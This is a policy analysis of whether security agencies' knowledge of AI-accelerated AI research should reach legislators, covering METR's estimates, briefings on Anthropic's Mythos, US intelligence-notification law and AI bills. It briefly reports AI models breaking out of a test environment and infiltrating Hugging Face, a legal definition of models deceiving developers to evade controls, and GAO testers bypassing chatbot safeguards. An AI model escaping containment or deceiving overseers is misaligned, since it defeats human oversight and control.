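# Should Legislatures Be Briefed on AI Acceleration That Security Agencies Know About?

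## What security agencies and legislators are each told about AI acceleration

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now use those models to do part of the work of building the next ones. AI acceleration is the resulting speed-up in AI research and development. Governments have reason to care because a model's dangers tend to grow with its abilities, and a faster pace leaves less time to prepare for each new model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote in November 2026 that the pace determines how quickly the risks increase, and that policymakers struggle to gauge it because most of the research happens inside the companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

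Governments get some information about AI acceleration, but unevenly. Intelligence, defence and law-enforcement agencies deal directly with developers, as do the government bodies that test AI models. They run the models, hear private warnings and negotiate safeguards. Legislators depend on public information and on what developers and officials choose to tell them. The American record for 2026 is the fullest, and it shows a good deal of communication with both groups.

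### How AI speeds up AI research, and how developers measure it

Engineers improve a model largely by trial and error. They propose a change to the training data or method, write the code, run a small experiment and use the result to decide whether to include the change in the next full training run. An AI system can take over some of these steps, and the better model that results can take over more of them, so each improvement may speed up the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI".

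Developers publish several figures on AI acceleration that measure different things. One is the share of the work that a model carries. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said this was the share for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a grade on Anthropic's own scale for work that Claude carries while people supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades.

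On 6 September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in a post called "Research acceleration" that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

Neither claim shows how fast the models are improving. A model could lead a quarter of the work and barely speed up the whole if the other three quarters held it back. Staff impressions are no better a guide. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models and had access to the polls, treated them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Speeding up one person's task also does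 not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Dividing the current rate of improvement by the rate in an earlier period gives a measure of acceleration. METR did this for Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to training data, computing figures, interviews and the test scores of unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the factor since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

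METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The headline figure may be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. It could also be too low if automation spreads to more of the research.

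The estimates rose through the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, a blogger who expects the worst from this trend, lists at least 1.5 in the technical document that Anthropic published with its model Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and then METR's 1.9. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not yet released, so anyone who could see only released models would have had the lower number.

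Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to this same factor, so its exact value matters. Zinner (2026) describes the rule in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoting the company's documents at length in a newsletter he writes with a bot. The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, which nobody claims to have built. The second requires Anthropic to observe, or expect, as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would deliver in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic adds that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

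For most of 2026 Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling. In its August risk report it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, it reported that it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it still judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it filed an amended prospectus and declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The earlier finding therefore now applies only to one released model. Anthropic disclosed the change in the amended prospectus, a document written for investors, and Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

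### What reaches the executive

Security agencies learn about AI acceleration most directly by using the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, had access to it by May, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, while the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA reportedly lacked full access. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the Defense Department was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities even though it had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of Claude. It also mentions a quarrel within the administration over which agency should test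 AI models. Agencies therefore knew different things, depending on their access and, to some degree, their relations with the company.

CAISI, a division of the Commerce Department, is the body formally responsible for testing. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Regardless of who directs the staff, test results can reach the president's advisers without going through any legislator.

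In early August 2026 the administration added a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in mid-September that the review's parameters were unclear and that industry observers doubted its force. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that it was still unreleased on 6 October and that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials to ask how much influence the industry had had on it. The senators were still asking about the review's rules rather than its findings.

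In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In September, the heads of the largest developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord consists mainly of internal and external safety audits.

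"Voluntary" may understate what has grown out of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also described a Senate bill that would require government approval before any advanced model's release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. Trump put the Force under his national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in October ("Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar", Gizmodo, October 2026).

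Most of the information known to pass through these channels concerns hacking ability and safeguards. In the same week in December, for instance, the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. No published account describes a developer giving an agency an estimate of its research pace. But early access to unreleased models would give an agency much of what it needs to make one, since unreleased models raised the public estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

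### What reached Congress

In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee two separate classified briefings on their most capable hacking models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* called them among the first briefings lawmakers had received from the two companies on the cyber threats from their new models. The sessions covered the models' implications for critical infrastructure and touched on a White House accusation that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House. Anthropic said that it regularly briefs congressional staff on capabilities and their implications for national security.

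On 13 May, Anthropic executives gave the committee's members a live demonstration of how Mythos identifies and reasons through software vulnerabilities. The session was closed but evidently not classified, because the committee's Democrats then asked for a classified briefing. Several of the people with the most reason to attend were absent, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Attendees spent much of their time discussing how to keep the American lead in computing power and which agencies were using Mythos.

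The NSA also briefed legislators itself, though very few of them. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had briefed him and the chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. Warner gave no further details. Members of a second committee heard about Mythos, the most sensitive model of the spring, from the company.

The mood changed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing in the middle of the month on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*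 (Gold, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Todd Young pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices could use ordinary chatbots but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools under discussion.

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists what he wanted senior officials to explain: what the administration was doing about testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China, and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The list did not include the pace of AI research, so an official could have answered all of Schumer's questions without mentioning that Anthropic's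 rate of progress had nearly doubled.

News coverage up to 4 December contains no report that the administration gave this briefing. It may have gone unreported, but a briefing for a hundred senators is hard to keep quiet. Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified AI briefing in July 2023, and Schumer, then majority leader, described it to the press the next day, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. His 2026 demand therefore probably went unmet.

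Congress pursued parts of the subject by other means. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, ran covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four and got usable help with planning an attack from each in under 12 hours of testing. Such tests need no cooperation from the White House, but they cover only products that the public can buy. The White House may now filter what Congress learns from companies. Defense Daily also reported that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with it on those requests. These contractors presumably include developers that sell to agencies.

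*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and by at least 259 to 173 in the House, and that their senators re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December. From January the party will control the committees and subpoenas that Congress can use to question security agencies. It has not agreed on which committee should handle AI, and some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues against doing this work in secret, and says the nine closed forums that Schumer held in 2023 left neither a comprehensive public record nor much public understanding of what needed to be done.

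### Pace, methods and security failures

A call to "brief legislators on AI acceleration" can mean three quite different disclosures, and the public already has very different amounts of each.

The pace of AI research is the most public information about acceleration. Anyone can read METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate, Anthropic's 26 per cent figure and its declaration of 10 November. But METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written "less than a factor of 2" in public, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Both statements are true, but they give rather different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models of mid-July had crossed the company's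 early-warning threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Forecasts for future models also remain private, and the declaration of 10 November depends on forecasts. METR's measurement covers only Anthropic.

Anthropic guards the methods behind the speed-up most closely. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give rivals a road map. The removed material is a company secret, not classified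 information, so laws that require agencies to inform Congress may do little to reach it unless an agency holds it. According to public accounts, only Anthropic and, in part, METR have it.

Security failures are partly public. OpenAI disclosed that its models had infiltrated Hugging Face, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own, so legislators could read about these events like anyone else. The details that would help someone repeat a failure stay private, as do the remedies. The Government Accountability Office withheld the prompts that had defeated the safeguards, and the White House and the companies kept their safety measures secret. These details and remedies are the clearest case of agencies knowing things that most legislators do not.

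None of the reporting on the 2026 briefings documents a case in which a developer or an agency kept AI acceleration from legislators after security agencies had learned of it. The two closest cases concern other matters. The White House withheld its testing framework, which is a procedure. The NSA used Mythos, a hacking capability, before most members of Congress had seen it, though the NSA's chief did brief the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The best evidence on pace went to the public and to legislators on the same day. A secret notification would leave little trace in the press, so the lack of a reported case is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an open programme.

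The question is partly about a case that has not yet arisen, though most of the conditions for it exist. Anthropic has declared that its own threshold for research pace has been met, based partly on what it expects from future models, and it has not published some of its forecasts for those models. An office under the national intelligence director is setting terms for the developers' outside auditors. If a developer next forecast much faster progress, and shared that forecast with the office but cut it from the public version, the agencies would know how fast the research was going and legislators would have only an older figure.

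## What the law already requires agencies to tell legislators

American law requires the president and the intelligence agencies to tell Congress about their secret work without being asked. Because this duty covers only what the agencies do, Congress's claim to see a company's report on its own research depends on which office received the report and what officials did with it next.

### The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed

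Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes the president responsible for keeping the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned activities. It does not give the committees a veto. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every department or agency involved in intelligence activities. These officials must report significant plans and failures in writing and explain why they matter. They must also hand over any material they hold about intelligence activities that either committee requests. A separate rule for covert action allows the president to notify only the Gang of Eight in extraordinary circumstances.

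Section 3092 applies only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". An official could classify a forecast of AI acceleration as such a matter. But under section 3091, nothing in the act authorises officials to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. Together, the provisions give an agency better grounds for limiting how it delivers information, and to how many people, than for refusing to deliver it.

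The term "intelligence activities" is harder to interpret. Section 3091 specifies only that it includes covert action and financial intelligence. Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on American intelligence since 1981, defines it as everything the intelligence agencies may do under the order. Neither definition mentions a subject such as AI.

The wording of the duty began as a non-binding request in the Senate's 1976 resolution creating its intelligence committee and became law in 1980, according to *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a 1997 study by Snider, a former general counsel of that committee. Snider distinguishes information for overseeing the agencies from "substantive" intelligence, meaning what the agencies have learned about the world. Congress wrote the 1980 duty for oversight, but the committees treated it as covering both, arguing that they could not judge the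 agencies' performance without seeing the intelligence they produced.

A 1992 law added a separate duty to give Congress intelligence "where appropriate". Snider, who wrote that language, recalls that executive officials accepted it as a description of what they already did. When Congress created the Director of National Intelligence in 2004, it gave the director the same duty without the words "where appropriate". A developer's forecast could fall under this provision, because the law defines "national intelligence" broadly enough to include information gathered inside the United States on any matter bearing on national security. But officials would first have to treat the forecast as intelligence, and the provision sets no deadline for passing it on.

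Congress once imposed a wider reporting duty for atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of both chambers fully and currently informed of all its activities. The Defense Department had to do the same for everything in the department related to developing or using atomic energy, and any other agency had to answer the committee's requests on the subject. Because the duty covered the technology, nobody had to decide whether a particular document concerned spying. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and has written no equivalent for AI.

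### Three possible recipients

Congress has its strongest claim when a developer reports to the NSA, because the NSA is an intelligence agency. Even then, lawyers could argue that receiving an unsolicited document is not an activity. That argument weakens once analysts assess the document, run the model it describes or change their plans because of it. It would be hard to argue that the duty doesn't cover the NSA's own use of Mythos. The NSA chief's briefing for Warner and Cotton would not be enough by itself, since the ordinary duty is to inform the whole committee, not just its two leaders. If the agency volunteered nothing, either committee could still request the developer's report under section 3092, provided its members knew or guessed that it existed.

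A report to CAISI has much weaker protection. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not one of the 18 US intelligence agencies, and testing an American company's model for safety is not intelligence work in the ordinary sense. Section 3092 does cover activities carried out "for or on behalf of" any part of the government, so it might cover a test that CAISI ran to help the NSA with an intelligence task, but it would not cover a routine test.

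The committees that oversee Commerce can ask for test results. A 1928 law also lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, ask for them, so a minority can make the request. It is unsettled whether those members can enforce the request in court. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed a group of House members to sue over an unanswered request. They dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling.

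An informal call from a company's chief executive to the White House would not by itself create a duty to tell legislators. The president must keep the committees informed of intelligence activities, and taking such a call is not an intelligence activity. If the president then ordered an agency to act on the call, the agency's action might be reportable, but a committee would learn the reason for it only if officials explained it or the committee asked. Advisers could also claim that their discussions with the president were privileged.

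Snider gives an example of how the routing of intelligence can keep Congress uninformed. After the first US–Soviet arms-control agreements of 1972, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, had all intelligence on Soviet compliance sent only to a high-level committee in the National Security Council. Kissinger admitted delaying some reports for up to two months, and a House investigation found that others had stayed there for six months. Today's duty to inform Congress did not exist then. It would now cover much of that material because agencies had collected it, which is not true of information from a developer's telephone call.

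The Super Intelligence Force falls between these cases. Section 3092 binds its head, Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence. But setting terms for a company's outside auditors looks more like regulation than intelligence, so the administration could reasonably argue that the committees have no automatic right to the auditors' findings. The committees would have a better case if Clayton's analysts used those findings to compare American AI progress with China's.

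### Trade secrets and voluntary agreements

Much of what a developer might report is commercially valuable. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises the disclosure. A cautious official therefore has good reason not to volunteer a developer's report to a senator, but an agency has much less reason to refuse a committee. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep trade secrets from the public, but it does not authorise them to withhold information from Congress. In 1976 a federal appeals court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural-gas reserves, although the company objected that they were trade secrets.

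Congress can also provide in advance for its own access to information that companies share in confidence. One law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. Without the company's consent, officials can't use that information for most purposes outside the law's own, but they can disclose it to either chamber of Congress and to committees with jurisdiction over the matter. No similar provision governs what a developer tells CAISI about its research.

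Developers have worked with CAISI under voluntary agreements since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones with its predecessor. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency's promise of confidentiality cannot override a committee's legal powers, but it can make the agency less willing to cooperate, because a developer that dislikes seeing its forecasts sent to Congress can stop sharing them. An official might therefore withhold a report to protect the relationship, even where no law requires the agency to withhold it.

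Companies have fewer defences when Congress approaches them directly. A committee can subpoena a developer for documents that no agency has held, including the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's public report. Trump's instruction that federal contractors work with the White House on congressional requests may slow their answers, but it does not release a contractor from a valid subpoena.

### Who controls secret information

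Congress and the president can each cite the Supreme Court in disputes over access to classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Court held that a civil-service board could not review the substance of the denial. It reasoned that the president's authority to control access to national-security information comes from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Presidents' lawyers have since cited this passage to argue that the president may decide what Congress sees.

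The case does not go that far. The dispute was about which executive body could review a personnel decision, and Congress had not requested anything from the Navy. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which at least leaves room for statutes such as sections 3091 and 3092.

Congress's argument rests on *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why the Justice Department had failed to prosecute corruption under Attorney General Harry Daugherty. His brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, ignored two subpoenas, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court upheld the Senate's power to compel his testimony, reasoning that a legislature cannot make laws wisely without information about the conditions it wants to change. The case fits AI acceleration well because Mally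 Daugherty was a private citizen, like the chief executive of an AI developer. But he held no state secrets, so the case does not settle what happens when the president objects on security grounds.

Agencies also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the law generally requires specific authorisation for intelligence spending. If an office refuses to inform a committee, the committee can cut or freeze its budget, which may work faster than a lawsuit. This leverage is less useful against a developer that shares its findings for free.

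Snider wrote in 1997 that no case in which the executive refused Congress's request for intelligence had reached the courts, so judges had never decided when it may refuse. The nearest case was probably a 1976 dispute over letters in which the FBI had asked AT&T to help with warrantless wiretaps. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the letters from AT&T, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court in Washington first sent the department and the subcommittee back to negotiate, and in 1977 ordered a compromise that let the subcommittee's staff check a sample of the documents. A committee that subpoenaed an AI developer over White House objections might well end up in the same position.

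No court appears to have drawn the boundary since. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court set conditions for congressional subpoenas of a president's personal papers, but the case concerned financial records, not secret intelligence. Other disputes of the period, over testimony and Justice Department files, were usually settled before a final ruling, so the boundary still depends mostly on bargaining. Snider found that the agencies and committees relied on unwritten, informal understandings about access. Congress has since amended section 3091, in 2010, to require written procedures from both the president and the committees, but each side still decides how hard to press.

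### Reports under California and EU law

Newer laws require developers themselves to report, but to executive bodies rather than legislatures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must send a summary every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the documents most likely to discuss AI doing AI research. However, the assessments cover the risk of mass casualties or very large losses, and a developer could describe that risk without saying how fast it is progressing.

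Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office, usually within 15 days of discovery. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the office must send the state legislature and the governor an annual report that aggregates information about these incidents and omits the companies' identities. It may also forward individual incident reports to legislators or the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security.

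Neither provision covers developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 exempts these summaries from public-records requests and does not require the emergency office to pass them on. California legislators will therefore get a yearly report on past incidents, but not necessarily the risk summaries that the emergency office may receive each quarter.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give more information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the act's threshold for systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without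 undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds detailed safety reports on each model. It lists automating AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. It also asks them to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. The AI Office may therefore receive the kind of forecast that American agencies get only by agreement.

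The EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to send developers' reports to the European Parliament. The office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it shares reports with national authorities where appropriate. Members of the Parliament can question the Commission, which must answer, but the act gives them no right to a particular developer's report.

### The provisions pending in Congress

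Two bills before Congress in 2026 might have narrowed the American gap. The first is the annual bill authorising the intelligence agencies. The Senate committee's version, S. 4615, reached the Senate's calendar in May, and *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026) describes 11 sections on AI. One would start a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares intelligence and threat information with developers. Another would have an NSA centre offer outside researchers a facility for AI security work, including testing models before deployment. The committees would receive regular reports on novel uses of AI before the intelligence agencies adopt them, and a risk analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses exports of AI technology.

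None of these sections would require an agency to report what a developer has told it about the speed of research. Section 609 of the bill could make such reporting less likely by limiting "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and "national intelligence" to matters involving foreign threats. The present definition is broad enough to cover an American company's forecast, but under the new one officials could say that progress at Anthropic or OpenAI was not intelligence unless a foreign state was trying to steal it. Section 308 would declare that the Director of National Intelligence has no law-enforcement powers or internal security functions, which could make it harder for the committees to treat the Super Intelligence Force's work with American companies as part of the director's intelligence role.

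The House intelligence committee approved its own version of the bill in a closed session in July. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes a new chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and ExecutiveGov reports more money for access to the most capable models. Both provisions concern how agencies use AI.

The other bill is the annual defence authorisation. In June Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed an amendment to it that deals directly with AI acceleration. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon prepare for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields, including research and self-improvement. The Pentagon would review developers' safety policies and define tiers of capability. The abilities it would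 consider include research that produces "increasingly powerful artificial intelligence".

The Armed Services committees would receive a first report and briefing within 180 days of enactment, and then annual ones with the Pentagon's findings on what advanced AI means for national security. This would be the closest thing in either bill to a regular account of AI acceleration. It would still leave a large gap, because the required classified annex concerns China's military AI, and the Pentagon could comply without reporting how fast any American developer is progressing.

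It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). In early December lawmakers had not agreed on total defence spending and faced a government shutdown on 11 December (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*).

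The intelligence bill may depend on the same negotiations, because last year's intelligence act passed as part of the defence act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Neither committee's new version appears to have become law by early December. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities would have to reintroduce it.

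A reporting rule would not guarantee compliance. In the same statement, the two committees complained that the intelligence agencies had not set up the working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine that the previous year's act required, and had not answered repeated inquiries about it. In response, the committees ordered the agencies to create the group within 30 days.

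## Which decisions legislators cannot make properly without the information

Security agencies could learn a good deal about AI acceleration without being legally required to tell legislators. Whether Congress should change the law depends on what legislators need the information for. One common answer is that they need it to give real consent. A democratic government is entitled to do costly or dangerous things because elected representatives have agreed to them, and representatives cannot properly agree when officials withhold a relevant fact.

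### The argument from authorisation

Legislatures approve spending, make law and answer to voters. Consent is weak when people give it without knowing a decisive fact, and AI acceleration may be such a fact for some legislative votes.

Congress controls what agencies spend, but Anthropic and OpenAI finance their research privately and can speed it up without a vote in Congress. The argument therefore cannot show that legislators must approve acceleration itself. It applies to the votes they do cast, on matters such as agency budgets, model testing and export controls.

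Secret briefings can improve legislators' decisions without helping voters judge those decisions. A senator who learns a secret in a closed briefing may vote more wisely, but she cannot explain the vote to the people who elected her.

Medical law has a test for when missing information weakens consent. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding on treatment. By analogy, a fact is decisive if a reasonable legislator who knew it would probably vote differently or attach different conditions.

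The analogy is imperfect, because legislators decide for other people and have a duty to find things out. A member who could have asked and didn't has little to complain about. Ignorance that everyone shares doesn't spoil a vote either, since legislators always act under uncertainty. Members have the strongest complaint when the official asking for their vote knows the missing fact and withholds it. The vote still binds, but it is weaker evidence that the public's representatives agreed.

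Whether acceleration is decisive depends on the vote. A law that gives a regulator two years to write rules relies on a guess about what AI will look like in two years. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic held across the industry, those two years would see roughly four years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. That should affect deadlines, reporting intervals and expiry dates. It matters much less to a ban on sexual deepfakes or a rule about where companies may build data centres, because those harms already exist. METR's estimate is public, so legislators can claim ignorance only of the developers' forecasts and the pace at other companies.

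### The $9 billion request for chips

In May 2026 officials told the *New York Times* that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced computer chips for the spy agencies (*White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, Philadelphia Inquirer). The agencies run AI on classified networks that are not connected to the public internet, mostly through Amazon's cloud service. Those networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA and the NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The new chips need specialised liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity, so much of the work is building data centres to hold them.

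The sum is large by the standards of intelligence spending. The published request for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most of the spy agencies' work, was $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Congress had raised the programme's budget by $4.8 billion the year before, as ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports, so the chips alone would cost nearly twice that increase.

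A legislator who wanted the agencies to have the best tools could have voted for some of this money without knowing anything about AI acceleration, because the agencies lacked equipment that private companies had. But acceleration affects how much to spend, on what, and how soon.

Suppose the data centres would take 18 months to build. This figure is an illustration, because officials have predicted a significant delay without giving its length. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, the models available when the data centres opened would be 18 months ahead of those available when Congress voted. At twice that pace, they would be the equivalent of 36 months ahead, and METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace gives 23 to 54 months.

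A legislator who knew this would have reason to vote sooner, but also to distrust a plan sized for the models of 2026. She might prefer to spend more on buildings and power supply, which can outlast one generation of chips, or to rent computing year by year. She would also expect the agencies to ask for more money later. Experts quoted in the *Times* report already expected larger sums to follow.

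A legislator would need to know the agencies' own estimate of how much computing future models will use, as well as the rate of progress, because a better model does not always need more computing. Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation.

Most of what developers guard closely would make no difference to the legislator's vote. She doesn't need to know Anthropic's research methods or how much of its work Claude leads. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so the equipment would date quickly even if AI research stood still. She needs about a page of information, covering the expected pace of AI progress with its range of error, when the equipment will be ready, and the computing that models will use then. That forecast would be of little use to a rival company.

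In May nobody had publicly given Congress such a page. METR had not yet made its estimate, and Anthropic was still reporting no sustained doubling of its pace. The leaders of both parties in both chambers did receive a general version of the argument in a letter of 26 May from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2026) wrote that models improve "on a timescale of months" while new computing takes much longer to field. He asked for more than one-time funding and compared a government stock of computing to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but did not mention that AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome because its newest models needed the chips in question and it still had to reach its own agreement with the NSA.

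Acceleration would also have affected how the request compared with other spending. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI, the government's testing body, into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A member who expected steady progress could reasonably fund the chips now and leave CAISI's funding for another year, but that choice looks worse if each new model arrives sooner than the last.

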